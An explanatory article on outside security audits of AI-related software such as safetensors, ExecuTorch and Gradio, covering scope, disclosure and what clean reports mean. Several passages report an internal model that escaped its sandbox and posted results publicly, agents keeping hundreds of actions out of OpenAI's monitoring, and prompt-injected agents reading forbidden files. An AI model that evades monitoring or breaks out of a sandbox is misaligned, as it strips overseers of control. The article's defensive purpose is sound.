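# External security review of safety-critical AI software: audit scope, disclosure policies and credit for findings

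## What is safety-critical AI software, and who reviews it from outside?

In an external security review, people who do not work for a software maker look for ways an attacker or an accident could defeat its software's protections. Makers of browsers, payment systems and operating systems have commissioned such reviews for decades, and AI companies now do the same. *SafeTensors* (2023) is a catalogue entry by Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, for two weeks' work on a library that reads AI model files. It also refers to two audits from September 2026, one for OpenAI and one for Google.

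Safety-critical AI software is ordinary code whose failure would remove a safety or security property that someone claims an AI system has. For example, if the code that keeps an AI agent off the internet breaks, the agent can reach the internet, and its maker's claim that it can't is false however well the model behaves. A spell-checker in a chat program is not safety-critical, because if it breaks, users just see misspelt words.

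The code consists of ordinary components such as file parsers, permission checks, log filters and key exchanges, which a security engineer who has never trained a neural network can read. Whether code is safety-critical also depends on what its maker has claimed. For example, a filter that decides which lines go into an error log is routine in a web shop, but it is safety-critical in a service whose operator promises never to see users' messages, because one careless log line can leak a message.

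### Five kinds of safety-critical code

A trained model is distributed as a large file of numbers that a program has to load. PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building models, used pickle for this, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data. An attacker can therefore write a pickle file that looks like a model but takes over the computer of whoever opens it, as the nonprofit research group EleutherAI explains in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Safetensors is a model-file loader from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and its format holds only numbers and their labels, with nothing to execute. It also loads files faster, but EleutherAI calls the safety guarantee its main asset, so it joined Hugging Face and Stability AI in ordering an outside audit.

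A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. Testers use sandboxes to measure how well a model can hack without letting it attack real systems. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, had run such tests in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access.

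Agents are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and calling other programs. Companies use monitoring software to record what agents do and raise an alarm at suspicious steps. This software can't catch actions it doesn't record. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions out of OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

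Inference means running a trained model on a user's request, which the company running the model can normally read. A confidential inference service runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which uses hardware isolation that should prevent even the machine's operator from reading what runs inside. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a remote attestation, which is evidence signed by the hardware that shows which code is running in the TEE. Meta built its Private Processing service this way so that WhatsApp users could have a model summarise their unread messages without Meta or WhatsApp seeing them.

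Such a service relies on cryptographic libraries. Private Processing uses HPKE, a standard way to encrypt a message to the holder of a key. It also uses Oblivious HTTP, which passes requests through a relay so that the receiving company does not learn the sender's network address, and RA-TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption protocol that browsers use. None of these began as AI technology, but if a library generates keys from predictable random numbers, an eavesdropper can work out the keys and read the requests, even when the code that uses the library works as intended.

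### Reviewing code and testing behaviour

Much of what AI companies call external testing concerns the model itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third-party assessments" to mean evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones) that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many early evaluations prompted a model much as a chat user would. In the simplest case, the tester collects answers and counts the bad ones. If a thousand randomly drawn prompts yield no bad answers, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad answers to prompts drawn the same way is below about 0.3%. This bound does not apply to attackers' prompts, which are not drawn at random.

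A code reviewer can reason from the program that a certain input must take a certain branch and end in the wrong place, and a single run will usually confirm it. The finding holds for one version of the code, and a programmer can often fix the flaw by changing a few lines. A behavioural flaw, meaning a fault in how a model responds or acts, can't be fixed by editing a few lines of code, so the developer has to retrain the model, reword its instructions or add a filter.

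Behaviour testing and code review overlap wherever code acts on a model's output. Meta lists both prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and conventional software exploits as ways into its service. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes a case in which ordinary software flaws in an agent product became useful to an attacker only when combined with hijacking the agent. The two kinds of weakness can also combine without an attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote about an internal model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models had stopped. In one test it got around its sandbox and posted its results to a public code repository. The incident required both the model's persistence, which a behaviour tester might have caught, and a hole in the sandbox, which a code reviewer might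 have caught.

### Who reviews, and on whose terms

Outsiders review this code through at least six routes. These routes share many techniques and differ more in payment and permission. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual contracts vary.

| Kind of review | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned audit | The maker, or organisations that depend on the software | Client and audit firm, in a written agreement | Usually source code, documentation and contact with the developers | The client; the public if the client agrees |
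| Penetration test | The system's operator | The operator and the testers, who agree targets and dates | A running system, sometimes with source code | The client, and seldom anyone else |
| Bug bounty | The maker, for each valid report | The maker, in published rules | What any user has, plus whatever the maker publishes | The maker first; the public if the rules allow |
| Unsolicited research | The researcher, an employer or a grant | The researcher, within the law | Public code, products and services | Whomever the researcher tells, usually the maker first |
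| Embedded assessment | Varies; some assessors take no payment from the company | Company and assessor negotiate, and the company controls access | Internal models, code, documents and some staff | The company; the public after possible redactions |
| Certification | The organisation that wants the certificate | A published standard, applied to the parts of the business that the organisation puts forward | Policies, records and interviews, rarely code line by line | The organisation sees the report, its customers the certificate |

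An audit is a commissioned, time-limited examination of named software that ends in a written report. Penetration testers try to break in. Under one of the definitions that the US standards agency NIST lists for *penetration testing*, evaluators mimic real attacks, often on live systems and data, and look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. The same firms sell both audits and penetration tests.

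A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment for valid reports of flaws. Bounty hunters start with only what a customer has, which is very little for a confidential inference service. When Meta extended its bounty to Private Processing, it therefore promised to publish its program binaries and part of its source code. Outsiders also do unsolicited research. For example, HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, studied the Hugging Face service that converts older model files to safetensors, apparently without a commission from anyone. Such researchers choose their own questions, so they can examine things the maker would rather they didn't.

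Embedded assessors work inside an AI company, with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI announced four such assessors in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the company's list of what they may see, including source code, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved states of a model in training). Critics object that OpenAI keeps too much control over the terms, because it can withhold some information from one assessor, Apollo Research, and selects the staff Apollo may interview, as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August 2026 investigation of an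 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as a quotation in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* confirms, but OpenAI still decided what METR's staff could access.

Certification is the form of review furthest from the code. An accredited body checks an organisation against a standard such as ISO 42001, which covers how the organisation manages its AI work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an approach "informed by" ISO 42001, among other standards, but any company can use that wording without an outside check.

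### The vocabulary, with one invented bug

Suppose a small company sells Paddock, a sandbox for AI agents. The company promises that an agent can read files only in the folder /work. Before Paddock opens a file, it checks that the file's full path begins with "/work". One customer keeps passwords in a neighbouring folder called /work-keys. The paths of those files also begin with "/work", so Paddock lets the agent read them.

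This is a vulnerability, a weakness through which someone could defeat a protection. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, reproduces three NIST definitions of the term. Two cover weaknesses that could be exploited or misused. The third also covers weaknesses that a threat source could trigger, and another version in NIST's glossary explicitly includes accidental triggering. Under the broader wording, Paddock is vulnerable even if nobody attacks it, because an agent looking for a missing file could enter /work-keys by accident.

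A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they can already do and what needs protection. Meta divides its threat model for Private Processing into assets, threat actors and threat scenarios. For Paddock, the assets are all files outside /work. The actor might be a stranger who has hidden instructions in a web page that the agent will read, and the scenario is that the agent obeys and requests /work-keys/passwords. If Paddock's makers instead assume that an agent only does what its owner wants, a reviewer who accepts that assumption has little reason to test the address check and may miss the bug.

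How fast a reviewer finds the bug depends on her access. With the source code, she can read the line that compares the first five characters and may need a minute to see the mistake. Without it, she has to request files from outside and happen to try a folder whose name starts with the same five characters. Practitioners call the first white-box review and the second black-box review. A reviewer can also have partial access, such as the compiled program without the source code. A specialist can take the compiled program apart, but slowly.

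In an audit report, the bug becomes a finding, which is a numbered problem with a severity rating and a recommendation. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) rates each problem on two scales. Severity measures the harm and runs from informational to high, with "undetermined" for cases that the auditors could not settle. Difficulty measures what an attacker needs, from a public tool or simple script (low) to privileged access (high). Paddock's bug has low difficulty, since a short script can try neighbouring folders. Its severity is high if many customers store passwords in those folders and low if the folders are usually empty. A finding need not be a vulnerability. One of the ten in the Safetensors report was that the library had too few tests with hostile input.

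Paddock's programmers now write a repair. A sound repair finds the file's real location and compares whole folder names, but a hasty one might block /work-keys by name and leave /work-old open. To catch such mistakes, auditors often return for a fix review, a second, shorter check of whether the repairs work.

The next steps are less settled if the finder is a stranger rather than a hired auditor. Suppose she reports the flaw to the company on 1 March and they agree to publish on 30 April. This is coordinated disclosure, and the sixty days in between are the embargo. During the embargo, the company can prepare a fix before most attackers learn of the bug, but customers who might have moved their passwords don't learn of it either. On 30 April the company releases version 2.4 with an advisory, a notice to users that versions up to 2.3 have the flaw and that they should upgrade or, if they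 can't, move sensitive folders elsewhere. The flaw also gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so that customers, scanning tools and other researchers can use the same identifier for it.

### Three kinds of claim

In NIST's guide to security testing, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) include finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance with a policy among the purposes of testing. Some reviewers of AI software also try to show that a protection holds. These aims call for different evidence, and evidence for one does not automatically support another.

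The existence of a specific flaw is the easiest claim to establish, because one example is enough. When a reviewer requests /work-keys/passwords, Paddock returns the file, and anyone with the same version can repeat the experiment. A search that finds nothing is less conclusive, because the next reviewer may try a folder that the last one did not. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws in safetensors.

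A reviewer cannot show that software has no flaws at all, but may be able to show that it lacks a flaw somebody has described exactly. For instance, a reviewer might show that, under stated assumptions, Paddock opens a file only if it really lies inside /work, whatever address an agent requests. This claim covers all inputs, including those nobody has tried, so it requires a proof or something close to one. The proof depends on its assumptions, for example that the operating system reports file locations correctly and that no other program swaps one folder for another between the check and the opening. If an assumption is false, the passwords can leak even though the proof is valid.

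A certifier usually attests that a company's employees followed a process, such as having two engineers approve each change to the address check. This can be useful to know, since careful habits plausibly prevent some bugs. But following the process doesn't rule out any particular bug, and two engineers may well have approved the line that compares five characters.

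## How is the scope of an audit fixed?

Before an audit starts, the client and the audit firm agree on what the auditors will examine, in which version, against which attackers and for how long. This agreement is the scope, and the two sides usually write it into a contract called a statement of work. The scope limits what the report can be evidence for. Auditors who spend a week on a file parser, for example, learn almost nothing about the servers that run it.

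The safetensors audit is a good example because it was small. Two people did the main work in one week in March 2023, and Dahlgren and colleagues' report, delivered that May, describes most of the scope along with the results.

### The question and the code

A client usually starts with a question it wants the audit to answer. For example, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI planned to make safetensors the default format for saved models and wanted an outside auditor to confirm that it was safer than pickle.

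The instructions in a pickle file can call almost any function on the computer, and Python makes those calls as it loads the model. The file can therefore read passwords or download more malware while the model appears to load normally. EleutherAI conceded that Hugging Face could do little about the pickle files already on its site except flag suspicious-looking ones. A safetensors file contains only the model's tensors (tables of numbers) and a short header in the text format JSON that lists each tensor's name, shape and position.

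Dahlgren and colleagues divided what the client wanted into four questions. Could an attacker use the library to run code on someone's machine or crash a program? Does the library check a file well enough while reading it? Do the project's tests include hostile files? Is the format described precisely enough that two programs will always read the same file the same way? The auditors called the list non-exhaustive, which left them free to follow other leads, but all four questions are about the library and its file format, and they don't cover Hugging Face's website or whether a model behaves well once loaded.

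The next step is to name the code. The auditors recorded the repository and one commit, an identifier that fixes the exact state of every file in it. Programmers change a live project constantly, so "the safetensors library" would be too vague a target. With the commit, anyone can fetch the same files years later and check a finding. An audit of one commit can go out of date quickly. Hugging Face repaired most of the problems within weeks, and each repair produced a version that the auditors had not read as a whole.

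### Attackers, exclusions and effort

The safetensors report has no separate threat model, but the auditors wrote short attack scenarios for most of their findings. The attacker is usually someone who makes a malicious file and gets another person or program to load it. In none of the scenarios does someone break into Hugging Face and alter the library itself, and the report offers little help to readers worried about that threat.

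The report has no list of exclusions either, so readers have to infer them from the target. The repository contained convert.py, a script that turns old pickle models into safetensors files, so the script was in scope, but any server on which Hugging Face might be running it was not.

The scope should include the auditors' time as much as the code, because the same target and questions lead to a very different search in two person-weeks than in twenty. In this audit, two consultants worked from 20 to 24 March, a total of two person-weeks, and delivered a draft the following Monday.

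The time available also limits which methods auditors can use. Dahlgren and colleagues ran automated tools that flag risky code patterns and outdated components, measured how much of the code the project's own tests exercised, and read the library by hand, focusing on input checks and memory errors. They also wrote property tests, in which the programmer states a rule that should always hold and the computer searches for random inputs that violate it. Their rule was that saving some tensors and loading them again gives back the same tensors. To make the tests pass, the auditors had to assume things that the format's description did not settle, such as whether a tensor may have a dimension of zero, so writing the tests also gave them evidence on their fourth question.

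The scope also covers the review of fixes, and the contract settles who may publish the report. Trail of Bits returned on 26 April for a fix review, in which it looked only at the code around each repair. It licensed the report to EleutherAI and made it public at EleutherAI's request. If EleutherAI had not wanted it published, outsiders would probably not know what the auditors found.

### Ten findings and the word "safe"

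The auditors reported ten findings. They rated none as high, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and left one undetermined. Nine of the ten concerned data validation, meaning that the code did not check its input well enough.

One medium finding was that the library did not compare the positions in the header with the real length of the file. An attacker could append anything after the last tensor, and the file would still count as valid. This makes it possible to create polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once. One program might load a polyglot as a harmless safetensors model while another loads it as a backdoored model in a different format. The auditors demonstrated this with the report itself, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four example polyglots. Another medium finding was that a multiplication used to compute tensor sizes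 could overflow, letting a malformed file pass the checks and crash the program later. The third was that the library had too few tests with hostile input. The existing tests executed over 87% of the lines in the library's core, but rarely the lines that handle bad input.

One of the three low-severity findings was that parsers disagree on how to handle a header that uses the same name twice. Hugging Face's parser rejects the file, Python's standard parser keeps the last entry, and a popular Go parser keeps the first. Someone could exploit this to make one file load as different models in different programs. The other two were a missing bounds check, which could crash a program or return wrong data, and unpinned Python dependencies, which might let an installer pick an old, vulnerable version. The informational findings covered tensors of size zero, a possible crash while saving malformed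 metadata, and the library accepting infinities and "not a number" values without documenting it.

The undetermined finding, number 8, concerned convert.py. The script has to open pickle files to convert them, and it opened them without restrictions, so a malicious model could take over any machine that ran the conversion. The auditors could not rate the harm because they did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own site and, if so, with what protections. Hugging Face could presumably have told them, but the rating was still "undetermined" after the fix review.

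In that review, Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face had also fixed the tenth, on tensors of size zero, but withdrew the fix because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors. For finding 8, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt to the script, which Trail of Bits accepted as resolving it, though its longer-term advice had been to load the files in a restricted mode or delete the script.

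EleutherAI then announced the result under the headline "Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default". Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that the audit had "uncovered significant flaws", and they never called the library safe. They rated its arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak", and its memory safety and error handling "strong". The headline is defensible in a narrow sense, because the auditors found nothing against the library's central promise that loading a safetensors file does not run code, and most of the flaws were gone by the time of the announcement. But EleutherAI could more accurately have reported that two people looked for a week and found no way to run code through a safetensors file.

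In the summary below the headline, EleutherAI wrote that the auditors had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but did not mention finding 8, whose title contains the words "arbitrary code execution". The sentence is literally true because nobody had rated that finding as critical, but a reader who saw only the announcement would be misled about what was in the repository.

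### Nine weeks on ExecuTorch

ExecuTorch runs PyTorch models on phones and small devices, loading them from files in its own format, PTE. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges audits of free software, hired Trail of Bits to examine it, with support from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project. Three consultants spent nine engineer-weeks on the audit in January and February 2026 (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026, *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*). The auditors limited their review to one commit. Their main question was whether a malicious PTE file could corrupt the memory of the program that loads it.

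The auditors found many ways that a malicious file could make ExecuTorch fail. ExecuTorch calculates how many bytes a tensor needs by multiplying the number of elements by the size of each. The auditors built a file with a tensor of 2²¹ × 2²¹ × 2²⁰ = 2⁶² elements at four bytes each, which comes to 2⁶⁴ bytes. A 64-bit integer holds at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the result wraps round to zero. Zero passed the check that the tensor would fit into a 64-byte buffer, and the program began to write 2⁶² numbers into it. The test program crashed. An attacker who chose the numbers carefully might instead be able to take control of the device.

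The safetensors auditors had found the same kind of overflow and rated it medium, while Cygan and colleagues rated the one in ExecuTorch high. Much of the difference comes from the programming language. Safetensors is written in Rust, which stops a program that reads outside its memory, so the worst outcome there was a crash. ExecuTorch's core is in C++, which lets the program continue and overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Cygan and colleagues suggested a language like Rust for the next generation of ExecuTorch.

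Fuzz testing was the most productive method. A fuzzer feeds a program many slightly damaged files and records which ones make it misbehave. The auditors extended the project's existing fuzzer with what they called a relatively simple test, and they credit it with 23 of the 42 findings. They also wrote search rules for the patterns behind bugs they had already found, and these rules found 26 more places with the same mistakes.

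The auditors rated 8 of the 42 findings as high severity, 14 as medium, 19 as low and 1 as undetermined. Some of these ratings depend on assumptions about attackers. One data loader had an overflow in its bounds check, but the auditors assumed that devices using this loader mostly get their models from firmware or trusted storage. An attacker would struggle to supply a malicious file to such a device, so the auditors rated the difficulty as high and the severity as low. They rated a similar overflow in other loaders as high severity. If a manufacturer used the first loader for models downloaded from the internet, the low rating would no longer apply to its product.

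Unlike the safetensors report, the ExecuTorch report lists what the auditors did not cover. They looked at the code for four kinds of hardware accelerator but did not examine six others in depth, including those for Apple's CoreML and Qualcomm's chips. They searched the mathematical routines for known bad patterns but did not check every routine. The tools that prepare a model for export were not a main focus. The review also left out the layers that connect ExecuTorch to Android and iOS, which is a large omission because people run the software on phones.

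Cygan and colleagues were "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered", and they advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources until the project had much better input checks. At the fix review in late April, the ExecuTorch team had resolved 37 findings, partly resolved three and left two open. It had also begun to build a layer that validates a whole file before use. For one partly resolved high-severity finding, the team had switched off the dangerous feature in open-source builds but kept it in internal builds, where it planned to phase it out. One of the open findings was in another project's code, and for the other the team could not agree on a sensible upper limit.

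OSTIF published the report with an announcement that gave the number of findings by severity, linked to the full text and urged users to update. OSTIF also said that the work was limited in size and focus and that a complete review of the components would help. It did not mention the auditors' conviction that serious flaws remain or their advice about untrusted models. A developer whose phone app downloads models from strangers needs that advice more than the number of findings.

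### Just outside the line

*Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reports that the Hugging Face conversion service HiddenLayer studied in 2024 ran convert.py, the script from finding 8. The warning Hugging Face had added did not help here because it appeared to people who ran the script from a command line, and the service ran it behind a web page.

The researchers took an ordinary image-recognition model and put an instruction that printed "hi" into its pickle file. The instruction ran on their own copy of the service, but the conversion then failed because the script stops if the old and new files differ in size by more than 1%. Since their code ran before this check, they used it to replace the checking function with a harmless one. The altered model then went through Hugging Face's real service too. The service's bot, which proposed converted files to model owners across the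 site, kept its access token in the environment where this code ran. An attacker could have stolen that token and offered tampered models under the bot's official name. The researchers say they did not take the token. In their own test space, they showed that injected code could stay in place and affect later visitors.

This is consistent with the audit. It confirms finding 8 and adds a fact the auditors lacked, that Hugging Face was running the script for the public. HiddenLayer wrote that, to its knowledge, the safetensors format allows safe loading. The attack came through the pickle file that the script took as input. The output could be a valid safetensors file and still contain a model that somebody had swapped or sabotaged, and no check of the file format can remove that danger.

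An audit that covers servers as well as the code users install can find flaws that a review of that code alone would miss. When Hugging Face hired Trail of Bits in 2024 to audit version 5 of Gradio, its tool for putting a model behind a web page, the scope included the servers through which Gradio users share their demos. According to Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), the auditors found a misconfigured web server that gave outsiders access to Docker, the program that starts and stops software on the machine. They used this access to gain full control of the server. An attacker could have sent the traffic of shared demos through their own machine and recorded uploaded files and chats.

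Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024) lists four scenarios in the audit's scope: apps on a user's own computer, apps on public servers, shared links, and the automated pipeline that builds Gradio. Trail of Bits reported that the pipeline used outside components without specifying their exact versions. GitHub Security Lab (2024) separately reported a way for strangers to steal secret tokens from the pipeline and gain write access to the repository. The lab sent its report in July 2024, the month of the audit, so it is hard to say whether the auditors would have found the problem. A scope shows where auditors were supposed to look, but they can still miss problems there.

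The flaws of July 2026 were further from the scope of the safetensors audit. Diffusers is a Hugging Face library for running image, video and audio models. A model's repository can include Python code alongside the numbers, and diffusers is supposed to refuse to run this code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code`. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several ways round this refusal. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository but decided what to run in a later step, by slightly different rules. If the user had not named any custom code, the later step took the empty name, which Python writes as "None", added ".py" and looked for a file called None.py. The check at download did not look for that name, so an attacker only had to put such a file in the repository.

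Another way to bypass the check was to exploit timing. Diffusers fetched a repository's configuration first and the other files about 0.3 seconds later, in a separate request. Someone who controlled a popular repository could repeatedly add malicious code and remove it moments later, until it caught some downloads between the two requests. The GitHub user Vancir reported three more variants, including one in which a model loaded from a local folder skipped the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, traces these variants to the decision to put the check in the download function instead of where the library loads code. Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check there.

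The safetensors auditors never examined diffusers, and none of these attacks depends on the storage format. An attacker could take over the user's machine through None.py even if the repository kept its numbers in flawless safetensors files. So these flaws don't contradict the audit either, but they show that a model can be unsafe to download even if its files end in ".safetensors". EleutherAI's headline might have encouraged the opposite belief.

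### Who pays, and what that changes

The client pays for most audits and so influences the result before the report is written. It chooses the questions and the code to be reviewed, its budget limits the depth, and it has a say in what counts as serious. Under the scale that Dahlgren and colleagues used, a risk can be low because it is "not one the client has indicated is important". An audit firm can work honestly within such a scope, and the public can still learn little about the risks it cares about most.

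The client often controls publication as well, so the audits that outsiders can read are not a random sample. A company has good reason to publish a favorable report, but it may hold back an unfavorable one until it has fixed the problems, or never release it.

An auditor who hopes for more work from a client has a motive to be gentle. Trail of Bits described the Gradio audit as part of an "ongoing relationship" with Hugging Face, in an article the two companies wrote together. Its sales brochure, *Application security assessment* (2024), quotes Hugging Face's praise for the work. Still, the published reports don't look gentle. The firm told Hugging Face to abandon JSON in the next version of safetensors and rated three areas of the library as weak. In these cases, the firm's clients did most of the softening in the announcements they wrote.

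Paid auditors also get access that outsiders lack. The Gradio auditors were allowed to attack the sharing servers and could discuss repairs with the people who ran them, whereas an outsider who took full control of those servers might have been committing a crime.

Trail of Bits did all three audits, under different arrangements. The figures for Gradio come from Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024).

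| Software | Client | Effort | Findings (high / medium / low / informational / undetermined) | After the fix review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors, 2023 | EleutherAI, together with Hugging Face and Stability AI | 2 weeks | 10 (0 / 3 / 3 / 3 / 1) | 9 resolved, 1 fix withdrawn |
| Gradio 5, 2024 | Hugging Face | 4 weeks | 27 (8 / 1 / 11 / 6 / 1) | All fixed, according to Hugging Face |
| ExecuTorch, 2026 | OSTIF, with support from Alpha-Omega | 9 weeks | 42 (8 / 14 / 19 / 0 / 1) | 37 resolved, 3 partly, 2 not |

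In each of the three audits, the auditors reported roughly five to seven findings per week of work. This sample is too small to establish a rule, but the number of findings probably depends a good deal on how long the auditors looked.

The clients for the Safetensors audit had mixed incentives. EleutherAI, the client named in the report, used the library but did not make it, so it had its own reason to want an accurate result. But it ordered the audit together with Hugging Face, which made the library. Both organisations, along with Stability AI, had already planned to adopt the format, so a bad result would have been awkward for all three.

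ExecuTorch's maintainers were not the client for its audit. This arrangement helps projects that give their software away and cannot afford an audit. Trail of Bits licensed the report to OSTIF, so the maintainers would have found it harder to suppress a result they disliked. The report is marked "confidential" and its legal notice restricts it to OSTIF's internal use, but OSTIF published it, presumably with Trail of Bits' consent.

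Outside funding does not remove the other limits on an audit. The maintainers still have to cooperate, and they had about four months to make repairs between the draft and the final report. Cygan and colleagues wrote that nine weeks were too few for a codebase of that size. OSTIF's announcement was also milder than the report, as EleutherAI's had been. An organisation that arranges audits needs the goodwill of maintainers and donors, and OSTIF ended its announcement by inviting readers to support its work.

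The ExecuTorch report has the harshest overall verdict of the three, but independent funding may not explain its bluntness. The auditors had found eight high-severity flaws in code they could not finish reading, and they might well have written the same warning for a client paying for its own audit.

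## How much does a code audit find, and what does a clean report mean?

The ExecuTorch auditors were convinced that they had missed serious flaws, but they couldn't say how many. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software to check an audit report against. Researchers who want to measure what share of flaws reviewers find therefore give them code whose flaws the researchers already know.

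### Reviewers and known flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types: cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and SQL injection. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect a low threshold for reporting.

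These were hired developers, not professional auditors, who probably do better. But auditors usually review much larger programs, and nobody tells them how many flaws to look for.

What reviewers are told to look for strongly affects what they find. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code with two vulnerabilities, one of which was the use of MD5, an algorithm that attackers can defeat, to protect passwords. Of the developers given no security instructions, 79% missed the MD5 flaw. Some lacked the knowledge to spot it, while others were focused on something else or made wrong assumptions about the code. Developers who were asked to focus on security were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability. That figure must refer to odds, since eight times 21% is more than 100%. If it held for the MD5 flaw alone, the share who found it would rise from 21% to about 68%.

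In another experiment, 60 participants could not find a flaw in how a program checked its input, even after the researchers had told them it was there.

A client's questions can influence which security flaws auditors look for. The safetensors auditors were asked whether the library checked its input well enough, and nine of their ten findings were about input checking. The library may have had few other problems, or the auditors may have spent less time looking for them.

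### What a time limit does

Suppose two auditors have two weeks, about 160 working hours in total, to review a program of 80,000 lines. To read it all, each would have to cover 500 lines an hour, with no time left for running tests or writing the report. So they read some parts closely, usually those that handle untrusted data, and search the rest for patterns that have caused problems before, as the ExecuTorch auditors did with the mathematical routines.

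A pattern search finds mistakes that other programmers have already made, but it can't find flaws specific to one design, such as a rule that lets the wrong person approve a payment. Auditors can find those flaws only if they understand what the program is supposed to do, and learning that takes up much of a short audit.

A time limit also affects how much of a problem auditors report. Trail of Bits has written that a bug often points to a deeper issue, and that auditors may not have time to find all the other bugs that issue causes. Suppose Paddock, the invented sandbox, opens files in twelve places, each with its own copy of the same faulty address check. An auditor finds and reports two of them. The deeper issue is that the code has twelve copies of a check when it should have one. If the makers repair only those two, ten faulty copies remain, and the repair will still pass a fix review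 limited to the reported lines.

### Audited software that failed

The richest record of audited software that later failed comes from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. Their makers often publish audits, and large thefts are hard to hide. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of about $7.76 billion. In 105 of them (48%), the victim had had at least one public audit. Those incidents accounted for about $4.3 billion, or 55% of the losses.

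The 48% figure doesn't show whether audits work, because Beyer did not count the audited projects that were never robbed. If 80% of comparable projects had a public audit, thieves robbed audited projects at about a quarter of the rate of the others; if only 30% had one, they robbed them at more than twice the rate. Even if we knew the true share, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because audited projects may hold more money and so attract more thieves.

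A single theft, of about $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, makes up a third of the losses at audited projects. Without it, audited projects' share of all losses falls from 55% to about 45%. The thieves tricked the people who approve Bybit's transfers into signing a disguised change to a wallet contract. Auditors had reviewed the contract but not the interface the signers used.

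Beyer argues that most failures of audited projects had causes outside the scope of a normal audit, such as stolen keys and phishing. He counts nine of the twelve largest cases as outside the scope, but his own list seems to support only eight. It includes an $80 million theft from FEI/Rari through reentrancy, a well-known type of contract bug in which an attacker calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. Beyer does not discuss this case. He accepts three other cases as contract bugs, and says that the vulnerable code was newer than the audit, outside its scope, or on a path that the reviewers had not fully worked through. The last of these sounds like a bug within the audit's scope that the reviewers missed.

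Beyer works for an audit firm, Oak Security, which has an interest in this explanation, but the main point is plausible. Across all 218 incidents, about half of the losses came from stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and manipulated votes, which an auditor won't find by reading a contract's code. Similarly, the attacks that followed the safetensors audit went through a conversion service and a different library.

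AI software has no comparable record. Stealing funds from a smart contract leaves a public trace, but secretly reading users' messages in a confidential inference service may not.

### What a clean report does to the odds

A clean report is one with no severe findings. In an invented example, 50 of 100 programs have a severe flaw, and an audit finds such a flaw 60% of the time. The auditors report a severe flaw in 30 of the 50 flawed programs and miss it in the other 20. The 50 sound programs also get clean reports, assuming the auditors never report a severe flaw that isn't there. That makes 70 clean reports, 20 of them for flawed programs. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a severe flaw from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%.

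If p is the chance that the code has a severe flaw before the audit, and d is the chance that the audit finds such a flaw if it exists, then the chance that the code has a severe flaw after a clean report is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]. The table shows how this chance changes with p and d.

| Chance that the audit finds a severe flaw | If the chance before was 20% | If it was 50% | If it was 80% |
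|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

How likely the code was to be flawed before the audit matters as much as the quality of the audit. If the code was very likely flawed, a clean report from an excellent audit still leaves a 29% chance that it is, the same as a clean report from a mediocre audit of average code. Nobody knows the true detection rate of a real audit either, so the table is more useful for checking how confident a reader should be than for calculating a risk.

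Severe findings are a sign that the code was written in a way that produces severe flaws, and the auditors may have missed some. A report whose findings have all been fixed is therefore not equivalent to a clean report, though clients often present it as good news.

The 29% also applies only to the version the auditors read. If later changes have a 20% chance of adding a new severe flaw, the overall chance of a severe flaw rises to 43%.

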